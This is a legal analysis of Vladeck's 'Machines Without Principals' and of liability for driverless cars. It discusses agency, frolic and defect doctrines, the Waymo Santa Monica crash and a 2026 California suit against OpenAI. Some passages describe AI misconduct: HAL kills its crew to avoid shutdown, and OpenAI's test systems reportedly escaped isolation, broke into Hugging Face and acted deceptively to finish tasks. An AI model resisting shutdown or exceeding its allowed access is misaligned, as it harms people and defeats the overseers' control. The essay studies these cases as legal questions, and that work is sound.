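# David Vladeck's "Machines Without Principals" (2014): Who Answers for an Autonomous Machine

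## The essay and the legal rules it starts from

Liability law determines who must pay when one party's conduct or product injures another. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) examines how American liability law would deal with machines that act with no human at the controls, using the driverless car as the main case. David Vladeck is a law professor at Georgetown University who began teaching full-time after more than 25 years at Public Citizen Litigation Group, a public interest law firm that he directed for his last ten years there. According to his curriculum vitae (Georgetown Law, 2023), he headed the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, from 2009 to 2012.

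The essay appeared in March 2014 in the *Washington Law Review*, as part of a symposium on artificial intelligence and the law. The organisers had asked Vladeck what liability rules society should adopt for artificially intelligent machines, such as the driverless cars that might soon be on the highway. The question was then mostly about the future. Google's test cars had covered hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads, but with a person in the driver's seat, whom Vladeck compared to a potted plant. That person could still intervene by pressing a red button, touching the brake or turning the wheel. On one long test drive that Vladeck cites, the person did so twice, once for a cyclist who had run a red light and once for a car backing into a parking space. Google claimed at the time that its cars had had no accidents, except for one in which another vehicle hit a Google car from behind.

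Vladeck expects driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers, who doze, drink, text and lose their tempers. He cites an estimate that driver error figures in 95 percent of accidents. Some crashes will still injure people, for example when a child runs into the road or a tyre hits black ice at night. To simplify the legal problem, he assumes that the person in the driver's seat takes no part in the driving and so cannot be blamed for the crash. He sets aside criminal liability and the question of how well a car protects its occupants in a collision. He also excludes armed drones, because the law of war would override product liability there.

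### Principals, agents and frolics

The title comes from agency law, the rules on people who act for others. An agent agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. When a homeowner hires a broker to sell a house, the homeowner is the principal and the broker is the agent.

Agency matters for accidents because the relationship can make one party liable for the other's wrong, which is called vicarious liability. If a bakery's driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the cyclist can sue the bakery even if nobody else there did anything wrong.

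The bakery answers for the driver's conduct only within the scope of the driver's employment. To define that scope, Vladeck relies on a Restatement, a summary of American case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Restatements are guidance for judges and not law, but in practice they often have nearly the force of a statute, according to Hyperdimensional's essay series *How Should AI Liability Work*. Under the Restatement on agency, employees are within the scope of employment when they do work the employer assigned or otherwise act subject to the employer's control. They are outside it during an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, which lawyers call a frolic. A driver who stops for coffee between deliveries is normally still at work. If the driver takes the van to the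 seaside for the weekend, that is a frolic, and the bakery does not ordinarily answer for a crash on the trip. Vladeck applies this rule to machines using the example of HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Fault, defects and proof

Most accident claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, are based on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes that care to others. A driver is negligent if they run a red light while reading a text message, but not if they hit a pedestrian whom no careful person could have avoided. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, which can be very hard when a product has failed, because the evidence is usually in the manufacturer's files.

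Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbour's cracked wall however careful its crew was. Vladeck explains that strict liability took root in product cases as negligence became harder to prove. The Supreme Court of California gave the classic statement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which made manufacturers strictly liable when a product they put on the market has a defect that injures someone. The claimant no longer needs to show that anybody was careless but still needs to show a defect, so a manufacturer does not pay for every injury its products cause. Vladeck believes this leaves a gap for injuries with no identifiable defect.

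Vladeck lists several kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when one bicycle leaves the factory with a cracked fork. These cases are easier because the claimant can compare the bicycle with the maker's own specification. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as a fork too thin for an adult rider, and every bicycle of that model has it. Information defects and failures to instruct concern what the maker tells the buyer. For example, a cleaning fluid that gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach needs a label warning of the danger.

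Design cases are the hardest because the product is what its maker intended, so the claimant needs an outside standard to judge it by. American courts use two tests. The consumer expectations test asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A folding chair that collapses under an adult of normal weight fails this test, and a jury can see why without an engineer's help. The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. A power saw without a guard fails this test if a cheap guard would have prevented injuries without making the saw much less useful. The claimant usually needs experts and figures to prove a case under the risk-utility test.

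Which test applies depends on the state. The consumer expectations test comes from the 1965 Restatement. The 1998 Restatement abandoned it as an independent standard for designs and replaced it with risk-utility, which Hyperdimensional describes as more like negligence than strict liability. That seems right, because asking whether the maker should reasonably have chosen another design brings fault back in. Many courts did not fully adopt the change. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win on either test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the danger. Connecticut kept consumer expectations, but in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997) its supreme court let juries in cases about complex products also weigh the cost and feasibility of a safer design. The same driverless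 car could therefore be defective in one state and not in another.

Another rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), treats some accidents as themselves evidence of negligence or defect. If the steering wheel of a new car comes off in the driver's hands, a jury may infer a defect even though no one has identified the part that broke. Under the 1998 Restatement, the failure must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Vladeck remarks in a footnote that an otherwise inexplicable failure would probably not qualify, because nobody could fairly call it ordinary. The footnote matters to his argument because if courts inferred a defect from any crash at all, *res ipsa loquitur* would already cover the accidents that worry him.

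Congress has yet to replace these rules with a liability statute for self-driving cars, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, notes. The federal road safety regulator investigates crashes but leaves courts and states to allocate fault. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its council approved in October 2024, also looks to existing common-law tort doctrines for its principles.

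### Two questions, and a misreading

Vladeck splits the symposium's question in two. He asks how product liability applies when harm results from human error in designing, programming or building the car, or from a failure to explain its safe use, rather than from a driver's error. He also asks what rule should apply when a fully autonomous machine, one that acts without human direction and on information it gathers itself, causes injury in ways "wholly untraceable and unattributable to the hand of man."

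When human error is to blame, Vladeck finds the legal principles reasonably settled and straightforward to apply. He sees no justification for treating even a machine that thinks for itself differently from any other tool, except perhaps by holding it to a higher standard of care. He works through several versions of a street accident in which a pedestrian, Mrs. Arnold, steps in front of a car, and concludes that autonomous vehicles are unlikely to "tax our current product liability regime", provided that the failure can fairly be attributed to an identifiable person or company. Claimants may still lose or be unable to afford the experts, but Vladeck argues that courts can still use their existing rules to decide such cases when the car is driverless.

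Vladeck thinks the law has no satisfactory answer for inexplicable accidents, which nobody can reasonably attribute to a person or to a defect in the machine. He proposes a new rule of strict liability that would require no defect. The firms that built the car would share the cost, or the car itself would be a legal person and carry insurance. He starts from the principle that tort law does not ordinarily leave blameless people to bear costs that others have imposed on them.

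Vladeck writes that the accidents covered by the new rule would be "perhaps few and far between", and he later allows that there may be none. He thinks the number would be small because a driverless car constantly monitors its own performance, most new cars already had "black box" recorders in 2014, and nearby vehicles might also hold useful data. This reasoning is fair but incomplete. A recording may show that a car did not brake without showing why its software produced that result, and a claimant who has to prove a design defect needs to know why the car failed to brake at least as much as that it did.

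Vladeck thinks product liability will mostly keep working once cars drive themselves, although the title and the film together suggest otherwise. He writes in his conclusion that the present system will be able to deal with these machines "without significant modification" so long as people can think of them as agents of some legal person. In a profile by Puro (2026) for the law school of the University of Southern California, the tort scholar Gregory Keating recalls that early scholarship on autonomous vehicles assumed they would need an entirely new liability regime, and no such regime has emerged. That may or may not be a fair description of the field, but it does not fit Vladeck, who wanted a new regime only for the few cases left over, which might never arise. The absence of one today is thus poor evidence against him, since courts may not have had to decide an inexplicable accident.

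One real difficulty in Vladeck's thesis is that he marks the limit of existing law in two different ways. In the body of the essay, he holds that existing law works if someone can trace the failure to a person or a company, but in the conclusion he holds that it works if the machine still has a principal, someone for whom it acts as an agent. A machine can meet one condition without meeting the other. A car might depart from its instructions because a programmer made a plain mistake, so that its makers no longer control it but the accident is easy to trace. Another car might stay within its instructions, as far as anyone can check, and crash for reasons no engineer can reconstruct. Vladeck mostly writes as if a machine loses its principal at the same point that its failures become untraceable. Whether that is right depends on what it would take for a machine to stop being anybody's agent.

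## When a machine stops being anyone's agent

Vladeck calls a machine semi-autonomous when its decisions trace directly to the design, programming and knowledge that people put into it. People control such a machine by directing it or by keeping the power to override it. He places all the machines of 2014 in this class, including those that fly aircraft, perform surgery and study the surface of Mars. They are tools, and anyone who helped shape their decisions may have to answer for the harm they do.

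People deploy a fully autonomous machine but do not direct it. It acts on information it gathers and analyses itself, and it often makes important decisions in circumstances its makers did not anticipate. Vladeck borrows the term "sense-think-act" from AI theorists to describe a machine that takes in its surroundings, works out a response and carries it out with no human involved.

Surgical robots and autopilots are easy to classify. A surgeon operates the da Vinci robot, and in the lawsuits over its safety nobody has claimed that the robot should pay. Vladeck says these claims all rest on some form of agency theory, but that description is loose. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), one of the two cases he cites, the patient sued the robot's manufacturer, claiming it was defective, and lost. An autopilot keeps an aircraft on the course its pilots have set and corrects for wind, but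 it generally doesn't account for other traffic. The pilots must stay vigilant, and courts have held them to that duty.

The Google car of 2014 is harder to classify. The person in the driver's seat could take over at any time, so on the override test the car was semi-autonomous. Yet Vladeck expects the first fully autonomous machines to be cars of this kind, including those that merely let the driver choose to hand over control. He also sees good reasons for designers to discourage drivers from intervening. Someone who suddenly grabs the wheel may not have heard a siren or checked the blind spot, and will react more slowly than the car. If so, a car can have an override that nobody should use, and the override is then little evidence of who is in control.

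Today's robotaxis, such as Waymo's, carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but staff can advise a stuck car remotely, and the company decides where the cars may go and updates their software. Whether such a car is fully autonomous depends on how much independence the term requires, and Vladeck uses two standards.

The weak standard, in Vladeck's footnotes, requires only that the programming not determine what the machine will do in every situation, so that the machine has to learn how to handle cases its programmers never considered. The machine need not be able to choose to break a rule. A robotaxi whose software learned from driving data probably meets this standard, but so does a spam filter that learns from its user's mail.

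The strong standard comes late in the essay, where Vladeck describes a machine that chooses its own course and priorities. He adds that such machines might come to hold values their makers never tried to give them. A robotaxi falls well short of this, since the passenger picks the destination and the company sets the rules of driving. This is a problem for his argument because the cars he writes about need only meet the weak standard. A machine that sets its own priorities might plausibly have no principal, but a car that has learned to merge into traffic is still acting for its owner.

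Engineers instead classify cars by who performs the driving task. SAE International, which publishes technical standards for vehicles, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the car drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4 nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as a particular city, and at level 5 the car can drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4. The levels don't depend on how the software reaches its decisions. A level 4 car could in principle run entirely on hand-written rules and so fail even Vladeck's weak standard, while a level 2 car with a trained neural network could meet that standard even though a human was still the driver. The SAE levels help a court decide whether to blame the person in the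 front seat, but Vladeck already assumes that this person is not to blame.

### HAL and the frolic

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL runs most of a spaceship's operations under the nominal command of two astronauts, Dave and Frank. They begin to doubt HAL after it warns that an antenna will fail, and they agree to shut it down if the warning proves wrong. HAL reads their lips. It kills Frank during a spacewalk, turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members and refuses to let Dave back on board. Vladeck imagines Dave returning to Earth and demanding compensation for the four deaths. His argument that agency law would fail Dave has four steps:

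1. An agent who goes on a frolic, in defiance of the principal's instructions, no longer makes the principal liable.
2. HAL's makers had instructed it never to harm a human, and HAL defied them by its own decision.
3. HAL was therefore nobody's agent when it killed the crew.
4. HAL is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so agency law identifies no one who must pay.

Vladeck calls this argument "worth exploring" and says HAL "at least arguably" ended its status as an agent. His caution is justified, because each step is open to objection.

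The frolic rule determines whether an employer is liable for a particular episode, and it does not normally end the employment relationship. The bakery driver who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend is still the bakery's employee, and on Monday the bakery is again liable for the driver's carelessness. Vladeck writes that an agent on a frolic is no longer an agent at all, but the Restatement section he cites concerns the scope of employment. Under that rule, HAL would be an agent acting outside its job, not a machine without a principal.

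It is also doubtful that HAL was on a frolic. Under the same section, an employee is on a frolic only if the conduct is not intended to serve *any* purpose of the employer, so disobedience alone is not enough. In Vladeck's summary of the film, HAL tells Dave that the plan to deactivate it jeopardises the mission. Killing the crew to save the mission is monstrous, but it still serves an employer's purpose. Vladeck later says that HAL valued its own survival above human life. That may also be true, but an employee with mixed motives still intends, in part, to serve the employer.

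Some courts have extended employers' liability further. Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) discusses *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, causing the ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The sailor was serving no purpose of the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because drunken sailors crossing the dock were a characteristic risk of running a ship. It would have decided otherwise if he had damaged property in the street on his way back. By this reasoning, whoever ran HAL's mission would struggle to avoid liability, because they had put a thinking computer in charge of the crew's air and could hardly call its misuse of that power unrelated to the enterprise.

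The claim that HAL acted by its own decision has a different weakness, which is that such a decision does not rule out human error. Vladeck accepts that if a flaw in manufacture, design or programming explained the killings, existing law would almost certainly hold HAL's creators liable. He therefore supposes that the killings were "an unforeseen byproduct of teaching machines to 'think.'" On the next page, however, he supposes that the risk of rule-breaking is an inevitable result of such teaching, and he reports that scientists and philosophers have long worried about it. Makers who know that a risk is inevitable can foresee it, even if they cannot say when the harm will occur or who will suffer it. They can then be at fault for giving the machine control of life support without an independent safeguard.

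### Was HAL ever an agent?

The third step assumes that HAL was an agent to begin with. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior 2020) quotes the definition in section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which requires two persons and the consent of both. HAL is not a legal person, and it is unclear what would count as its consent. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

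Vladeck comes close to this point when he calls semi-autonomous machines "agents or instruments" of people and companies. He uses the two words interchangeably, but their legal consequences differ. An employer who did nothing wrong can be liable for an employee's carelessness. An instrument cannot be careless and has no duties to abandon, so courts don't ask whether it was on a frolic. If a crane drops its load on a passer-by, the passer-by sues the operator for using it badly or the maker for selling a defective crane.

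If HAL is only an instrument, the frolic argument fails, but part of the worry behind it remains. Dave would still have to prove that someone was careless or that the computer was defective, and he might be unable to. This problem of evidence can arise with a machine that has no priorities of its own and whose legal status nobody doubts. Vladeck's concern about untraceable accidents therefore does not depend on the HAL example, which adds little to it.

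A manufacturer's product liability does not depend on agency either. Under the rule in *Greenman*, manufacturers are liable because they put a defective product on the market. The maker of a defective toaster that sets fire to a kitchen is liable even though the toaster is not its agent and it gave up control of the toaster at the sale. If HAL had a principal, it was probably the organisation that ran the mission, but Vladeck also asks whether it would be fair to charge the companies that designed, programmed or manufactured HAL. A frolic might excuse the mission's operator, but it is no defence for the maker of a defective computer. Vladeck quotes a court's remark that "robots cannot be sued" from *United States v. Athlone Industries* (1984), which concerned a defective robotic pitching machine. The manufacturer in that case was still liable for civil penalties.

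Product liability requires a defect and a seller, and it has handled machines that were nobody's agents since its beginning. This undercuts the condition in Vladeck's conclusion, that product liability will be able to handle machines for as long as people can think of them as agents of some legal person.

### Treating machines as employees

Some scholars would nonetheless extend agency law to machines, because it holds employers liable even when they are not personally at fault. Lior proposes that an AI system's human principal should be strictly liable for the damage the system does, as an employer is for an employee. She concedes that there is "something inherently false" in comparing AI systems to servants, and defends the comparison mainly for the liability rule that comes with it. On consent, she argues that an AI system's connection with its principal is enough, because agency needs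 no formalities and can arise by operation of law.

Lior's account also offers an answer to the frolic argument. The frolic rule separates a human employee's work from their private life, but an AI system has no private life. Lior regards it as an agent for as long as it is switched on, so nothing it does can fall outside the principal's liability. In her view, the typical danger is excessive loyalty. A machine may take extreme measures to finish a job, whereas a human agent may neglect it for personal gain. She cites a robot that, when asked to touch its left ear with its right hand, tried to reach the ear through its own head. On the reading that HAL killed to protect the mission, its actions would be a much worse case of the same fault.

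This reply works if autonomy is judged by the weak standard, because a car that has learned to drive in ways its programmers did not specify still has no life outside its driving. The reply is less secure under the strong standard, because a machine that really set its own priorities would have something like the separate life that Lior says machines lack. She assumes that no such machine exists yet, and acknowledges in a footnote that free choice may one day not be limited to humans.

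The harder problem for Lior is choosing the principal. The candidates include the owner, operator, designer, trainer and programmer. In each case, she would ask who had the greatest ability to monitor, supervise and guide the machine. She expects this to be the designer or manufacturer more often at first, and the owner or operator more often as use spreads. One of her examples is a security robot that ran over a small child at a shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot and chose its patrol route, the centre would probably be the principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer and the centre would share liability.

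Lior opposes naming the principal in advance by statute, because control varies too much from case to case. So a family whose child is hurt may not know whom to sue until a court has examined who controlled what. She reduces this difficulty by making several principals jointly and severally liable, so the family can recover the whole sum from any one of them. Identifying the principal is easy for a robotaxi whose builder also runs the fleet, but it would be disputed for a privately owned car with another company's software.

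Huberman finds it odd that present law makes a company pay when its human driver carelessly hits someone, but may let it pay nothing if it reasonably replaces the driver with a machine that does the same thing. He would make those who deploy autonomous machines, whether users or distributors, vicariously liable for harm in the course of deployment, within limits set by the *Bushey* idea of characteristic risk. The machines would be "pure legal agents", able to create liabilities for others without being legal persons themselves. The law requires human agents' consent and imposes duties of loyalty on them because they have interests of their own, so he considers both requirements redundant for a machine that has no interests.

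A court following Huberman would compare the machine's behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done. It would not need to know why the software behaved that way, which removes much of the problem of tracing. The victim would still lose if the machine had driven as well as a reasonable person could. Vladeck's proposed rule for inexplicable accidents, by contrast, does not depend on bad conduct by a person or a machine.

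Greater autonomy weakens both proposals somewhat. The law makes employers pay partly because they can select, train and supervise their staff, but someone who buys a finished car can do little of this. Lior's control test would then tend to place responsibility on the manufacturer, and Huberman can hold a seller liable through his category of distributors. Victims might end up suing much the same companies as under product liability, but they would no longer have to prove a defect.

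### California's suit against OpenAI

A recent case resembles HAL more closely than a traffic accident does. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The industry calls such systems agents because they carry out tasks on their own, but that use of the word has no legal force. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

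Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public at large. California alleges that during testing OpenAI removed protections that it builds into its released models, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its systems had escaped. According to the suit, company officials acknowledged losing control of their systems more than 80 times in testing. These allegations concern what the company itself did and what it told the public. None of them depends on the software being OpenAI's agent in law, so arguing that the software was on a frolic would not be a defense.

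OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is asking for civil penalties, the surrender of profits and changes in business practices. If Hugging Face sued for damages, the case would raise different issues, and a court might have to consider whose systems these were and on whose behalf they acted.

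Even then, the frolic argument would be hard to make on the facts California alleges. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), whereas Vladeck's account of HAL depends on conduct that nobody foresaw. The complaint also describes models that take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". An employee who broke into another company's premises to finish an assigned task would be acting unlawfully, but would still be trying to do the job.

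## Accidents that can be traced to a defect

Vladeck takes his street accident from a real case, *Arnold v. Reuther*, which a Louisiana appeal court decided in 1957. Mrs. Arnold left other pedestrians standing on Canal Street in New Orleans and hurried into the road without looking. Mr. Reuther hit her as he turned left. He testified he did not see her until she was in front of his car, and she admitted she had been careless. At the time, a claimant's own carelessness normally defeated the claim, so she relied on an exception for cases where the defendant had the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. The court held that Reuther had done enough. It wrote that "a human being, no matter how efficient, is not a mechanical robot," and that the law had to allow him a fraction of a second to react.

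A machine needs no such allowance. Vladeck thinks a driverless car might well have seen Mrs. Arnold leave the pavement and stopped in time. He therefore predicts that the first court to hear a driverless car case will judge the car by what most other driverless cars can do and by its manufacturer's own performance specification, rather than by how well a reasonable person drives. The specification is a weak standard on its own, since a manufacturer could protect itself by setting it low.

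Courts may still compare an autonomous car with a human driver. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith expects courts to find fault with a car if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. In one of his examples, a careless driver runs a stop sign and hits a second car, injuring its occupants. A human driving the second car is unlikely to owe them anything, but if the car was driving itself, a jury may expect it to have detected that the other car was not slowing down and taken evasive action. Its manufacturer could then have to pay some or even all of the damages.

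A good overall safety record may not protect the manufacturer either. Smith expects courts to look narrowly at the crash in question and generally treat thousands of injuries prevented elsewhere as irrelevant. The tort scholar Patrick Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, agrees that being safer than human drivers is not a complete defence. But he would judge a proposed alternative design by its effect on overall safety, because a change that prevents one accident can cause others. For instance, moving a car's fuel tank to the back may reduce fires in side collisions but increase them in rear ones. Hubbard's approach seems sounder for software that controls a whole fleet, though a jury looking at one injured person may find Smith's more natural.

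### Twelve feet and fifteen feet

Vladeck next imagines Mrs. Arnold in front of a driverless car that is travelling at about 20 mph and has no broken parts. In the first scenario, the industry standard is that a car should avoid anything it detects at 12 feet, and the car hits her even though its sensors can detect her at 15 feet. In the second, the standard is 15 feet, but the sensors do not detect her until she is 12 feet away.

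Vladeck expects the plaintiff to win the first case under both tests for a design defect. The consumer-expectations test favors her because buyers can reasonably expect a car to meet its industry's standard. Under the risk-utility test, she would not have to devise a safer design and work out its price, because the 12-foot standard has already proved worth its cost in the market. The manufacturer would probably have to prove that its car was not defective.

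The second case is much harder because most driverless cars, perhaps all, would have hit her. The consumer expectations test could favor either side. Jurors who have heard that driverless cars will end accidents may expect the car to stop, whatever the industry's engineers tell them. Industry custom does not bind them, since a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, as Judge Learned Hand observed in the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). But a judge might overturn a verdict against the manufacturer, because the Supreme Court of California suggested in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test is unsuitable for complicated designs. Manufacturers can also lower expectations by telling the public that their cars cannot stop for everyone who runs into the road. Vladeck thinks it is a stretch to say that consumers reasonably expect otherwise.

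Under the risk-utility test, Mrs. Arnold would need an engineer to testify that a better design was feasible and probably an economist to testify that it was worth the money. The manufacturer's experts would reply that the car was already at the limit of what technology could do.

Vladeck introduces his numbers as the distances at which a car detects a person, but then describes the alternative design as one that cuts the *stopping* distance from 15 feet to 12. Detection depends on sensors and software, whereas stopping distance depends mostly on speed and tyre grip.

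A car travelling at speed *v* can stop within a distance *d* only if it decelerates at *v*²/2*d* or more. From 20 mph, stopping in 15 feet takes about 0.9 g (where g is the acceleration due to gravity), and stopping in 12 feet takes about 1.1 g. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can usually manage between 0.8 and 1 g, and less in the rain. The 15-foot standard is therefore already near the limit for an ordinary car on a good road, and the 12-foot alternative is beyond it. Both figures also assume that the computer reacts and the brakes engage instantly. At 20 mph, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 3 feet to the stopping distance, so even the 15-foot standard would then require 1.1 g. Read literally, the alternative design would require better tyres than ordinary cars have, and the manufacturer could win without anyone examining its software.

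Mrs. Arnold's better argument is that the car should have been going more slowly. A car that can stop in 15 feet from 20 mph can stop in 12 feet from about 18 mph. Vladeck excludes this argument by assuming in a footnote that the car's speed suited the conditions, but a real claimant would dispute that assumption, especially if the car was passing a crowded pavement. Smith points out that an alternative design may cost almost nothing if it only changes a few lines of code. The main drawback here would be slower journeys, which a jury can weigh more easily than the price of a new sensor.

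Vladeck also treats the collision as either avoided or not. If the car in the second scenario braked immediately at 0.9 g, it would hit Mrs. Arnold at about 9 mph. A human driver who took a second to brake would travel 29 feet in that time and hit her at 20 mph. She might still have a claim against the car's manufacturer, but for a much less serious injury than the human driver would have caused.

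### The Santa Monica collision

A similar accident happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator on board hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The child suffered minor injuries.

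Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its car "immediately detected" the child and "braked hard", slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. On that account, detection was not the problem. A car with ordinary tyres, braking as hard as they allow, needs only about 10 feet to slow by that much, so the distances were probably close to those in Vladeck's scenarios.

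Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. If the model is right, the car did much better than Reuther could have done once the child appeared. But the comparison seems to start the human driver at the same speed, and it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed on that street. By the same arithmetic, the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it completely in the same distance from about 16 mph.

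NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. It expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car and the company did after the impact. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done more harm. His point is fair, but a speed limit is a maximum, and a careful driver may go well below it when parked cars could be hiding children.

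By early December 2026, NHTSA had given no public sign of closing its evaluation, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, or of moving it to a further stage. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents to find their probable cause, lists all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. The two investigations may uncover evidence that a family could not afford to gather for itself. The child's own conduct could matter too. Police said the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

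### Broken sensors and unexplained failures

Mrs. Arnold's case would be easier if one of the car's sensors had failed, because she could claim a manufacturing defect and would only have to link it to the accident. Some states would let her sue without identifying a flaw in the part if she could prove that it malfunctioned and that nobody had misused, altered or neglected it. Maintenance could complicate her claim, because sensors degrade with age and the software needs regular updates.

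Claimants have also struggled when something other than a defect could plausibly explain the accident. Vladeck cites *Ferguson v. Bombardier Services* (2007), in which the claimants blamed a faulty autopilot for the crash of a military cargo plane. They had some evidence for this, but the court found it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly and a gust of wind had brought it down.

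A claim of inadequate instructions would not help Mrs. Arnold, who was not using the car. Such a claim matters more when a driver has to stay ready to take over, because the manufacturer may be liable for failing to teach that driver how. Hubbard also expects manufacturers to owe more warnings after the sale, since a company that can send messages to its cars can warn their users cheaply.

For failures that nobody can explain, Vladeck relies on the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints that some Toyota and Lexus models sped up on their own and would not stop when drivers braked. Engineers had many theories, including that tiny threads of tin might conduct electricity to the controls, but they could not identify a specific defect. Toyota nevertheless settled a class action for $1.3 billion. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3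 million over a crash that had injured a driver and killed a passenger, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury cases. Vladeck explains the verdict by *res ipsa loquitur*, because the jury apparently thought the car was a more likely cause than the driver.

Toyota's $1.3 billion settlement is weak evidence for Vladeck's point, because it compensated owners for the reduced value of their cars and produced no ruling on whether the cars were defective. Vladeck suggests later in the essay that Toyota may have settled because winning every case would have cost more than paying. A federal court order that he quotes in a footnote supports him better. Toyota had asked the court to reject Mrs. St. John's claim before trial because she could not identify a precise defect. The court refused, since a reasonable jury could infer from her testimony and other evidence that her Camry had kept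 accelerating while she braked.

But much of that other evidence came from experts. The Oklahoma jury also heard from a software expert, Michael Barr, who had studied Toyota's source code for the claimants and testified to flaws that could make a car accelerate. As Vladeck argues, courts can infer a defect without proof of one exact cause, but these claimants needed a good deal of expert help to support that inference.

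A defect should be easier to infer when a car has no driver, because no one could blame a passenger for pressing the wrong pedal, which was Toyota's explanation for Mrs. St. John's crash. But it may be harder to infer when the car belongs to a robotaxi fleet. Vladeck considers the inference reasonable when a failure recurs with some frequency and follows a common pattern. A fleet's operator can correct a fault in every car after the first accident, which would leave the first victim with no pattern to cite. Riggs told KQED that Waymo's fleet should not repeat the same error twice.

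In practice, failures do recur. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district had counted 19 cases by November. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A software correction can also help a claimant, because it is direct evidence that a better design was possible. Hubbard tentatively suggests that the claimant should also have to show that a reasonable programmer could have removed the error by the time the car was sold.

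### The cost of proving a defect

Hubbard and Smith share Vladeck's confidence in product liability, though for different reasons. Hubbard argues that courts can apply existing rules even when a car has learned its behaviour in ways nobody can predict. The claimant must prove, with reliable expert evidence, that the decision to use such a system failed the cost-benefit standard and caused the injury. Claimants who cannot prove this will lose, as claimants without evidence have for centuries. The company that sells the finished car is generally liable for its design, so the injured person need not work out which supplier was at fault. Courts can therefore probably decide these cases, but that does not make it likely that injured people will be paid, and Hubbard does not think the law should insure every victim.

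Smith is more concerned with the total cost of liability. He concludes that present law is "probably compatible" with automated driving, because manufacturers will pay for a larger share of crashes but there should be fewer crashes. In one rough estimate, he supposes that the industry pays 54 percent of what crashes cost society and that automation halves that cost. A robotaxi company could then cover its liability by charging about 8 cents a mile. He admits that the 54 percent is essentially arbitrary, but the estimate suggests that liability is unlikely to keep the cars off the road.

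The industry's ability to pay for accidents does little to help someone with a modest injury who cannot afford experts. Smith compared a decade of American verdicts from a legal database. Defendants won 35 percent of the negligence cases involving motor vehicles and 53 percent of the product liability cases. When the claimant won, the median award was $30,000 in negligence and $2 million in product liability. He suggests that part of this gap exists because complex litigation is too expensive for people with smaller injuries. A cyclist with a broken wrist, who could once have sued a careless driver, may find no lawyer willing to sue the manufacturer when an autonomous car is at fault.

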